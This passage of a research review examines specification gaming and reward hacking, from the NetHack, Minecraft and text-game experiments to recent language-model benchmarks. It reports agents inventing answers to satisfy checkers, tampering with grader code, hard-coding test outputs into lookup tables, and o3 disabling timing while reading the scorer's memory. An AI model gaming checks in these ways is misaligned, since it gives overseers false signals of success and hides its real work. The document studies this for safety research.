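D'Oro suspects that misalignment by composition will be more common among capable agents in open-ended settings, and mentions chatbots, which developers often train on several rewards at once. The NetHack experiment doesn't test this.

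The oracle trick also differs from cases in which an agent exploits the language model's own mistakes. Llama did make mistakes. It tended to prefer longer messages, and the reward ranked "It's a wall." among the best. In one comparison, Llama favoured "There is a staircase up here" partly because it mistook the staircase for a way deeper into the dungeon. But the oracle trick did not depend on these errors. With a flawless judge of messages, agents would still have learned to survive and fight, and the check would still have accepted a hallucination.

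### When the judge is the weak point

In ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles, the language model's judgement failed. Dharna and colleagues report that one model wrote puzzles meant to require a particular combination of skills from a set of ten, which included bit manipulation. After an automatic test of the code, a second model read each puzzle and labelled the skills it required. The label determined the puzzle's place in an archive, which the system tried to fill with every possible combination.

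In one experiment, the archive started with only three puzzles. The first model began to list skills the puzzle supposedly required, such as tree traversal, in comments at the top of its code, even when the code was simple and unrelated to those skills. The labelling model copied the skills from the comments, so most of the archive filled up and the system appeared to be producing a wide variety of difficult puzzles.

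Dharna and colleagues describe the comments as lies, but the first model may simply have been mentioning the skills the system had told it to aim for, as a programmer with the same instructions might. The labels were wrong in either case, and the researchers solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code. In NetHack, by contrast, changing what the language model read would have left the faulty check in place.

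A reward model failed in a similar way in Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project that searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the first version scored each prompt by how likely a classifier considered the answer to be unsafe. The search found strange prompts that confused both the classifier and the target model. The classifier then marked safe answers as unsafe, so the archive filled with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compares answers, which proved harder to fool. OpenAI's researchers had warned of this kind of failure in 2016, when they wrote that a neural network might give high rewards to strange situations.

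Neither project trained an agent by reinforcement learning, but a search that keeps whatever scores well also puts a judge under optimisation pressure. In reinforcement learning, a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model for too long on a reward for positive sentiment, and it began to steer every story towards a wedding party. Paul Christiano, who led the team, thought the reward model was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. If so, a small difference in confidence was enough to displace every other kind of story, even though the reward model was right that weddings are positive.

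A scorer can also harm training when the agent isn't gaming it. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) studied scorers that reward an agent for following written instructions. These scorers tend to give partial credit to behaviour that matches only part of an instruction. If the instruction is "cut down the tree", an agent might get some reward for standing at the tree or for cutting something else.

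Their analysis of a common learning algorithm suggests why this slows learning. The pull towards policies that reach the goal is proportional to how much higher their average return is than that of partly correct policies. If a complete solution earns 1, raising the reward for a partial one from 0 to 0.5 halves this pull. The partial credit also adds a pull towards the wrong behaviour. A complete solution still earns the most, so the agent should eventually learn it.

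Huang and colleagues tested this in three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. They used a scorer trained on 5,000 annotated clips and an artificial one that was given the correct route and could be set to give partial credit. Language rewards helped a basic learning algorithm, which did poorly in all three rooms without them. But agents trained with language rewards learned more slowly than agents that instead used a good exploration method. Huang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had made language rewards look better by comparing them with weak alternatives.

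This matters for the NetHack results too, but Klissarov and colleagues did compare Motif with the exploration method Huang and colleagues used, and with two newer ones. Motif did better than all three on the score task and the oracle task, although the oracle successes were mostly hallucinated. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, agents using Huang and colleagues' exploration method learned more slowly than Motif's but ended with a higher success rate.

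### A crafting glitch in Minecraft

The Minecraft case in *AI Finds A Way* involves a prior learned from video rather than text. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained a model called VPT to imitate people playing Minecraft. They recorded a small set of games along with the players' key presses and mouse movements, and used these recordings to train another model to infer the actions in a much larger collection of online videos. They trained VPT on those videos and the inferred actions, then used reinforcement learning to improve it at particular tasks, such as obtaining a diamond.

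In Minecraft, a player has to make a crafting table before making a wooden pickaxe, and needs such tools to obtain better materials. The agent was rewarded for each item it obtained. But because of a glitch in the game, if the agent clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared in the inventory without being made. The item was useless, but the agent still got the reward. Agents that started from the general VPT model learned to use the glitch and failed to learn even the steps needed to make a pickaxe.

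The researchers also tried starting from a narrower model, trained only on the first few minutes of human games, when players almost always make crafting tables and simple tools. Agents that started from this model did not fall for the glitch. The researchers attribute this to the model's stronger initial tendency to craft items properly.

Skill at the real task can make an exploit unattractive. An agent that crafts properly can go on to earn rewards for better items, which the glitch puts out of reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the glitch always gives a reward of 1. Proper crafting works half the time, and when it works it gives a reward of 1 and some chance of earning a further 10. If that chance is 5%, proper crafting earns 0.5 × (1 + 0.05 × 10), or 0.75 on average, and the glitch is the better choice. If the chance is 30%, proper crafting earns 2 on average, which is more than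 the glitch gives.

In the oracle task, skill had the opposite effect. Passing the check ended the task, so an agent that hallucinated the oracle lost no later reward. The exploit also required considerable skill, whereas the Minecraft glitch took only a few clicks. So whether a more capable agent games its reward more depends on how hard the exploit is to reach and what the agent loses by using it.

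Dharna and colleagues suggest that VPT's greater competence may have allowed it to discover new exploits. The comparison with the narrower model offers limited support for this, because the narrower model was better at the relevant skill. It seems more likely that VPT discovered them because its prior was broad but weak at one crucial step.

### What selected anecdotes can show

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Some involve foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, trained on broad data. Dharna and colleagues argue from these accounts that the models' common sense has not put an end to reward hacking, and that foundation models can "supercharge" the old failures by giving an optimiser a better understanding of what people expect and more ways to exploit it.

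The NetHack case is the best evidence that a language-model prior can create specification gaming, because agents with and without the prior faced the same faulty check and only those with it found the exploit. The Minecraft case is more mixed, since the glitch affected one human-derived prior but not another. ACES and Rainbow Teaming show that learned judges can fail under optimization pressure. They do not show that learned judges are worse than people or hand-written rewards, which have also failed under such pressure.

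The collection cannot show how often priors lead to gaming. Dharna and colleagues publicly asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, especially in ways that could seem unsafe, and contacted researchers who they thought might have one. Nobody would have submitted a project in which a language model prevented an exploit without anyone noticing. Suppose agents gamed their rewards in 30 of every 1,000 projects without a language-model prior and in 10 of every 1,000 with one. The priors would have cut the rate by two thirds, but a call for stories could still turn up plenty of cases in which an agent with a prior had gamed its reward.

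The original NetHack paper at least reports the tasks on which nothing went wrong. Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on five tasks and describe an exploit of the task check in one of them, under one of the two prompts they tried for that task. They discovered the exploit by watching the agent play. The success rate alone had looked like a breakthrough on a task that no one had solved without human demonstrations.

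## Experiments in which a language model restrains the agent's actions

In the NetHack experiment, the language model's judgement was added to the task reward, so a large enough task reward could outweigh it. A designer can instead use a model to make some actions unavailable or nearly unavailable, without changing the reward. Researchers have tested this mainly in text games, where the agent chooses written commands that a language model can judge directly.

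### The Jiminy Cricket study

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventures by Infocom. The games give points for solving puzzles, and how the player treats others mostly doesn't affect the score. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling every morally significant action a player could take. Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 (such as lying) to 3 (such as killing a person). An agent's immorality score is the total seriousness of its bad actions towards others in one episode.

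These games fit the argument that designers leave out what people take for granted. Some even reward harm. In human experts' walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral.

The agent was an existing design called CALM. GPT-2, an early language model fine-tuned on human play, suggests commands that suit the situation. A second network learns a Q-value for each command, which is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent chooses it. Hendrycks and colleagues added a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model, which they had trained on everyday moral judgements. The classifier read only the word "I" followed by the command. If its immorality score was above a threshold, the system lowered the Q-value of command a in context c:

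Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 × flag(a)

Here flag(a) is 1 for a flagged command and 0 for any other. CALM picks each command with a probability proportional to e^Q, so subtracting 10 divides a flagged command's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This nearly bans flagged commands, except in two cases. If GPT-2 generates only flagged commands, all their Q-values fall by 10 and the agent chooses among them as before. A flagged command also remains the most likely choice if its Q-value is more than 10 above every alternative.

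The researchers compared this filter with a method that subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action. They also tried both methods with a perfect moral signal, taken from the games' labels.

| Restraint | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier as a filter | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier as a reward penalty | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Perfect signal as a filter | 0.13 | 3.52% |
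| Perfect signal as a reward penalty | 1.26 | 3.64% |

With the classifier as a filter, immorality fell by 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it fell by 64%, and in 23 of the 25 games, but their own results show a fall of 39% and improvement in 22 games. The 64% may come from dividing by the wrong number, since 3.13 is about 65% more than 1.90. (They also describe a fall from 0.054 to 0.040, which is 26%, as 34%.)

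Two games, Starcross and Moonmist, account for just over half of the total reduction. Across the other 23, immorality fell by about a quarter.

Most of this harm was probably not specification gaming. An agent that chose among GPT-2's suggestions with an untrained network had an immorality score of 2.75, so training on the game's points added only about 0.4. In Starcross, the unrestrained agent scored 10.76 for immorality and made no progress in the game. The filter mainly stopped an agent from doing harmful things that it had little to gain from. Because no version completed even 4% of the games on average, the similar completion rates are weak evidence about how much a filter would hinder a capable player.

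### Why a filter may leave less to game

If the reward includes a penalty for harm, an agent will still do harm when the act earns enough to outweigh the penalty. If a theft earns 5 points and the penalty is 0.5, the best policy still steals. A strict veto blocks the theft however much it would earn. It also adds no reward that an agent could collect repeatedly, as the DoorKey agent did with its bonus for walking forward. A filter also works from the first step of training, whereas an agent with a penalty has to do some harm before it learns to avoid it. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the filtered agent behaved less immorally throughout training.

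With the perfect signal, the two agents had the same moral information but differed in both the method and the strength of restraint. The filter subtracted 10 from a command's value, while the penalty subtracted 0.5 from the reward in games where an agent could earn 30 points. A larger penalty might have closed much of the gap between the agents' scores of 0.13 and 1.26, so the results support the filter less strongly than they seem to.

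A recent robotics experiment made a more controlled comparison. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) had a vision-language model rate camera images for dangers such as nearby obstacles. They used these ratings to train a second network, called a critic, to predict whether the robot could still stay safe from its current position. The critic acted as a gate on training, so that the robot learned only from the task reward in safe situations and only to get back to safety in unsafe ones. On one navigation task, the gated robot reached its goal without a safety violation in 54% of episodes, compared with 33% for a robot trained with the same critic as a penalty. The gate also reduced the average safety cost, though only from 7.80 to 6.90. It shapes what the robot learns but does not block any actions after training.

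Penalties can work well when a system detects violations reliably. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language-model agent to carry out tasks on a computer and used fixed rules to penalise destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, with no clear change in task success, which was low throughout. In a separate test, a penalty with no reward for finishing the task reduced success to zero, because the easiest way to avoid violations is to do nothing.

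### What a check on single commands misses

The Jiminy Cricket classifier was right 63.4% of the time on a hard test of everyday moral questions. Given one immoral and one acceptable command from the games, it rated the immoral one as worse 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa is much smaller than current models, so these figures don't show what a current model could do. The results with the perfect signal suggest that better judgement would remove most of the remaining harm that the labels count.

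A filter that judged each command better would still miss some harms. "I turn the wheel" sounds harmless, but in some room it might open a floodgate. A series of innocent commands can add up to a theft, and an agent that walks past an injured person gives the filter no command to flag. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a reward penalty has an advantage because it comes after the action and can take the consequences into account.

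Engineers often base safety filters for other kinds of agent on the consequences of actions. They call such a filter a shield, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the risk of every action in every state from a model of the environment. This covers delayed harm, such as slipping into lava a few steps later, but it requires the precise definition of harm that designers hoped to avoid writing by using a language model.

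The agent can also learn wording that the classifier misses. If the classifier flags "kill the guard" but not an unusual phrase with the same effect, and the act earns points, training will reinforce the unusual phrase. Hendrycks and colleagues did not test for this directly, but later work on the same games suggests that the filter's success depends on which commands reach it.

### Teaching the agent not to suggest harmful actions

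Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, applied the restraint at an earlier stage by training their agent, GALAD, to suggest fewer harmful commands. They used Delphi, a model with 11 billion parameters trained on 1.7 million judgements about everyday ethics, to rate the actions in records of past games, because running it at every step of the game would have been too slow. They then trained a much smaller model to suggest commands, weighting each example by 1 minus the probability that the action was bad. An action that Delphi rated 90% likely to be bad therefore had a tenth of the usual influence.

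The tests covered 25 games, with five runs per setting. The harm score counts harm to the agent as well as to others, regardless of how serious the harm is, so it isn't comparable with the immorality scores above.

| Agent | Harm | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Jiminy Cricket filter | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| Same filter, suggestions learned from more data | 2.16 | 3.62% |
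| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with an added reward penalty | 1.53 | 2.45% |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harmful behaviour by 25% compared with the original filter. This appears to be the drop in harm per percentage point of the game completed. The harm score itself fell by 15%.

The third row gives more reason to doubt filters. The classifier was the same, but the model that suggested commands had been trained on additional game records, and harm was 46% higher than with the original suggestions. The researchers attribute the increase to a bias towards harmful behaviour in the records. The classifier may also have missed more of the new commands, but they did not test the new suggestions without a filter, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

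Adding a reward penalty to GALAD increased harm and reduced completion by about a third. This is further evidence against using noisy moral judgements as a reward, although the penalty came from a smaller version of Delphi with less than a tenth of the parameters.

The harm scores are uncertain. Ammanabrolu and colleagues had five people judge each of 210 labelled situations in context. These judges agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, but with the full label, which includes seriousness, only 24% of the time. The original labels deliberately ignore context, so breaking into a house is labelled bad whatever the reason. A filter that followed these labels perfectly would therefore block some actions that many people would accept.

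### MACHIAVELLI, where harm pays

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a better test of restraint when harmful actions are rewarded. In its 134 text games, which contain more than 572,000 scenes, the player chooses from a list of actions. Labels record harms such as deception, theft and killing, as well as attempts to gain power. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) describes a scene in which a masked hunter points a rifle at the player. Eliminating the hunter is one of the game's target achievements, so an agent trained on achievements is rewarded for doing it. According to *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reinforcement learning without any restraint reached their goals best and behaved unethically most often.

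Pan and colleagues restrained their agent during training by lowering the Q-values of actions that a classifier flagged, much as the Jiminy Cricket study had. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained this agent again on ten of the games and compared it with an agent restrained only after training. To restrain the second agent, they mixed its probabilities with those from classifiers that favour ethical actions.

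| Agent | Share of points earned | Ethical violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained on reward alone | 29.7% | 162 |
| Restrained during training | 27.7% | 106 |
| Restrained afterwards, equal mix | 15.6% | 100 |
| Classifiers alone choose | 11.9% | 95 |

Here, training on the reward created much of the harm, raising violations to 162. Restraint during training removed most of the increase and lost only 2 of the 29.7 percentage points. This is the most encouraging result for language-model restraints in these games, because the agent could gain from harm but found few ways around the classifier. However, scores varied widely between games, and an agent with more training or skill might find more ways to evade the classifier.

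Restraining the agent after training roughly halved the points it earned. An agent restrained only after training has no chance to learn other routes to a high score, as it could if it trained under the restraint. An equal mix of the agent's and the classifier's probabilities can also leave a harmful action likely. If the agent would kill with 90% probability and the classifier gives that action almost no weight, the agent still kills about 45% of the time under the mixture.

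The classifiers produced many false alarms. The classifier for killing caught 94% of cases, but its other scores imply that only about one in nine of its warnings was correct, because killing is rare in the data. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered each agent against a single kind of harm, less killing tended to go with more deception and spying, probably because the games often offer deception as the milder alternative.

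### Gaming the restraint itself

An agent can obey a rule yet defeat its purpose by seeking out situations where an exception applies. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. In one example, a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when an orange ghost is next to it. Eating ghosts still earns points, so the agent gains by walking up to orange ghosts and eating them. The example involved no language model, but a model that judges each action in context would probably accept self-defence too, and it might not consider how the agent came to need it.

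Alcaraz's remedy is to track responsibility. The system still counts the later behaviour against the agent if the agent could have made the exception less likely by choosing a different action. This requires estimates of each action's consequences, which a classifier that reads one command does not have.

Blocking an exploit doesn't teach the agent the task. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent earned a proxy reward of 23, partly by covering up dirt, but a true reward of 0. An agent trained with a constraint stopped covering dirt and earned the same proxy reward, but its true reward was only 2 out of a possible 4.

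### Staying close to a pretrained policy

Another restraint is the penalty that chatbot developers usually subtract from the reward when a model moves away from its pretrained behaviour. If π₀ is the pretrained policy and π is the policy in training, the objective is

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs x that π produces. It is zero if the policies are identical and large if π often produces outputs that π₀ would rarely produce. The number β sets how heavily π is penalized for diverging from π₀.

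Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the best policy for this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief in the light of evidence. The pretrained policy is the prior, the reward plays the part of the evidence, and the trained policy is the result. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole course through a task. Without the penalty, Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring output, even if the reward were perfect.

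The Jiminy Cricket filter has the same mathematical form. It gives unflagged commands a prior weight of 1 and flagged ones about 1/22,000, and e^Q serves as the evidence. A strict ban corresponds to a weight of zero, which no finite reward can overcome. In Korbak and colleagues' example of a chatbot that must never curse, the designer sets the probability of every text containing a curse to zero and leaves the relative odds of all other texts unchanged. A KL penalty alone does not impose such a ban, because a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

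### When closeness prevents gaming and when it delays it

An invented example shows the trade-off between the prior and the reward. A pretrained agent solves a task properly in 10% of its attempts and earns a reward of 1 each time. Once in a million attempts it finds an exploit, which earns 2. All other attempts earn 0. Under the formula, the best policy behaves as follows.

| β | Proper solution | Exploit |
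|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

Cutting the penalty for deviating from the language model's prior to a quarter of its value makes the agent go from rarely using the exploit to using it almost all the time. A higher reward for the exploit would have a similar effect. In such cases, the prior prevents gaming only until the optimisation pressure is strong enough.

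If the exploit earned 1, the same as a proper solution, the reward would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, and the exploit would stay 100,000 times rarer at any β. A pass-or-fail task check rewards both equally, so a KL penalty can prevent gaming there if the pretrained agent already solves the task properly more often than it finds an exploit. The Minecraft agents fit this pattern, since those that started with a strong habit of crafting properly did not end up exploiting the glitch. If proper solutions start out rarer than exploits, the penalty preserves that ratio too.

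The formula describes where training would end after unlimited search. In a short run, an agent that stays close to its prior may never try a one-in-a-million exploit, in which case training cannot reinforce it.

The evidence from language models suggests that a KL penalty delays specification gaming rather than preventing it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which the penalty produced more proxy reward at a given distance from the pretrained model but no more true reward. The penalty often had little more effect than stopping training early at the same distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model is still a proxy that a language model can exploit. The penalty can also measure the wrong kind of distance, as it did in the insulin task.

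Keeping an agent close to human behaviour helps most with exploits that people do not use, such as stopping indefinitely on an on-ramp, but offers little protection against harm that people do themselves. The experts who completed the Jiminy Cricket games had an average immorality score of 14.12, partly because they got much further than the agents. In Zork I, where the experts scored 34, the player breaks into a house and takes things from it, so an agent that imitated the experts would do the same.

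## When the agent is itself a language model

In most of the experiments so far, a language model helped to train or restrain an agent that had no information about what people wanted. The agent steering the CoastRunners boat, for example, had no information that the game was a race. In an agent built from a language model, the system that picks the actions has itself learned from human text. If knowing the intended task were enough to prevent specification gaming, such agents should rarely do it.

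Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that language-model agents do game their specifications, in anywhere from 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the task. Many of the agents were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reward in this training often comes from an automatic check of the task, such as whether a program passes its tests.

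### Gaming without training on the task

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In the data-entry setting, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. A scoring script checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script, then made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

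In another setting, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Two settings used programming problems with one faulty test, so a program could pass every test only by giving a wrong output. A customer-service agent could avoid bad ratings by not sending the rating link to rude customers, and an email assistant could hide a message that recommended a rival assistant. The other two settings used multiple-choice questions with prompts that revealed that an incorrect answer or an undesirable action would score well.

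Every leading model gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

Some of the settings leave doubt about what the user wanted. If a prompt states that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points, a model might reasonably conclude that the user wants the points. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that some ambiguity may remain, but point out that at least one model had a low rate in most settings. The customer-service and email rates are also biased slightly upward, because each is a difference between two conditions, and negative differences, which can arise by chance, are counted as zero.

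*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models on a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017. In some of these puzzles, the agent collects an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. A high observed reward with a lower hidden one indicates gaming. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of them a reasoning model. Each played 100 episodes of every puzzle.

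In one puzzle, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can also make them all look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the observed reward and 3.4 on the hidden one. In another, Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a square that the designers want it to avoid, but the observed reward penalizes this only when a supervisor is present. The model averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming appears without any training on the task.

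This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The prompts gave the models the grid, their own symbol and the four possible moves, but left out the goal and the reward, partly so that models would not recognise the puzzles. A model can hardly try to exploit a reward it has not been told about. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence.

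The study's main illustration has a similar problem. In Boat Race, where the agent should complete laps, GPT-5-mini ended one episode by stepping back and forth over a single rewarded square. But over all its episodes, its hidden reward (12.7) was higher than its observed reward (9.4), whereas the sign of gaming is an observed reward higher than the hidden one.

Çağatan and Zhao checked whether the missing goal explained the results. When they told the non-reasoning Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. The reasoning version scored 48.4 without being told to, so they argue that unclear instructions are not the main cause. However, the remaining difference could be due to poor play, and the test covered only one model and one puzzle.

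These results are more relevant to another part of the case for language-model priors, the hope that models will fill in what designers leave out. Three of the four models did not reliably work out from the grid that they should complete laps. The reasoning version of Qwen3 did, but it also scored well on a puzzle about accepting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect.

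### Does gaming come from the text or from later training?

A language model first learns from human text, and its developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning. Comparing models before and after this later training helps separate the effects of the two stages.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first reasoning training that included reinforcement learning. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. An increase of 170% would raise a rate from 10% to 27%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which makes sense because the training had relied heavily on coding and mathematics problems.

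Part of the increase may come from models becoming more capable. Some of the earlier models made too little progress in settings such as data entry to game them. For the same reason, an agent trained on the task reward alone in NetHack did not use the oracle trick.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program. A run counted as an exploit if it involved any of six kinds of behaviour, including reading the grader's files, tampering with the scoring code and faking the result of an earlier step. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as finding that reinforcement learning increases exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%.

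Thaman's paper reports the two rates for different models, 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The models share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning. V3's training on examples may have lowered its rate, and reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison is observational and does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

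The gap in exploit rates between V3 and R1-Zero is too large to be chance. Thaman's sample sizes imply about 275 scored results per model, or roughly 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. But Thaman also reports V3 rates between 0.4% and 0.8% in each of four groups of tasks, and two exploits cannot produce nonzero rates in four groups. The breakdown by task group is therefore less trustworthy than the overall difference.

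Thaman's other results suggest that reinforcement learning does not always lead to frequent gaming. OpenAI's reasoning models had gaming rates between 6.8% and 11.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed no gaming on the standard tasks, although Thaman says reinforcement learning was part of their training too.

Çağatan and Zhao compared the same Qwen2.5 models before and after training on the observed reward of the grid puzzles. The table shows the results for the two largest models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

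| Puzzle and model | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50.0 | about 25 | −56.0 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.5 | about 40 | −62.5 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24.2 | about 22 | −23.1 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35.2 | about 22 | −28.7 | about 0 |

(The first row leaves out one of three training runs, which stalled. The 14B runs had not finished converging.)

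The large gap between observed and hidden reward appeared only after training, so it did not come from pretraining on human text. Çağatan and Zhao write that training on the observed reward fails to improve the hidden reward and can make it worse, but in these four cases the hidden reward rose, though by less than the observed reward. The untrained models could barely play, and training made them more competent and more inclined to exploit the reward. In Boat Race, they learned to step back and forth over one arrow and never tried to complete a lap.

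The researchers attribute this to the models' initial competence, which leads the models to the nearest reward before they have explored anything else. They tried giving credit for individual moves, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its past moves and rewarding randomness, but none of these solved the problem. They did not tell the model the goal in any of these attempts, so the experiment does not show whether a model that knows the goal would resist the exploit. They also did not train an agent without a text prior for comparison, which would have shown whether the prior made the problem worse.

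*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment. A model gets descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, with instructions to find a general rule that tells them apart, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A weak check tests only whether the rule labels these trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the answers (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound). A stricter check first renames every train and car, so a list of answers fails but a real rule still works.

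Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, identically except that one received its reward from the weak check and the other from the strict one. About halfway through 500 training steps, the first copy's score on the weak check began to diverge from its score on the strict check, and the gap grew to about 3.5 points (the maximum reward was 10). The second copy's gap stayed close to zero. Both copies had the same text prior and the same amount of reinforcement learning, so the flaw in the weak check caused the first copy's gap. The experiment covers a single kind of puzzle and apparently one run per check, but it is the best causal evidence among these studies.

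They also gave 1,000 of these puzzles to released models. GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 368 of them and GPT-5 on 4. Models without reinforcement learning on automatic checks never used it, though the researchers had to guess how OpenAI had trained its models. OLMo-3 had received this kind of training and never used the shortcut either. Its successor, OLMo-3.1, had received more of it and used the shortcut on 13 puzzles.

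The comparisons suggest that later training on flawed checks produces much of the gaming, and that a prior learned from human text does not prevent it.

### Harder tasks and longer programs

Models game tasks more often when the honest solution is harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities for exploits. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude's increase is too small to be significant by itself). In the train puzzles, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half.

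More reasoning does not generally seem to reduce specification gaming. GPT-5 mini used the shortcut on none of the train puzzles at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Across the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, all six models compared gamed more at high effort than at low, although the difference was within the margin of error for three. For every model, however, more reasoning reduced gaming in at least one setting.

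Long programming projects are harder to interpret. SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a small data parser to a complete operating system. An agent sees a description and tests that mostly check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the description requires. Zhao and colleagues define the reward-hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

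Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, for example, had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points. The worst gaps grew with project size. The gap that 10% of runs exceeded rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In one case, OpenAI's Codex clearly gamed the task of writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Instead of writing one, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a table and wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run kept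 the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

But Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest but inexperienced programmer could produce the same result, so the gap between visible and hidden test scores is a poor measure of gaming in this report's sense. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. It barely changed on several other tasks.

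The results also differ on whether more capable models game less. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench. In *EVILGENIE*, a benchmark of programming problems, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that gaming fell over successive Anthropic reasoning models but showed no clear trend across companies. By contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes an experiment with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. These findings may be compatible, because a stronger model can solve more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, and Gabor and colleagues suggest that it may game harder tasks instead.

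### Knowing the intent and acting against it

Models can often recognise gaming, even in their own work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports several examples involving o3. In one, o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer and disabled the mechanism that would have timed the routine properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no each time.

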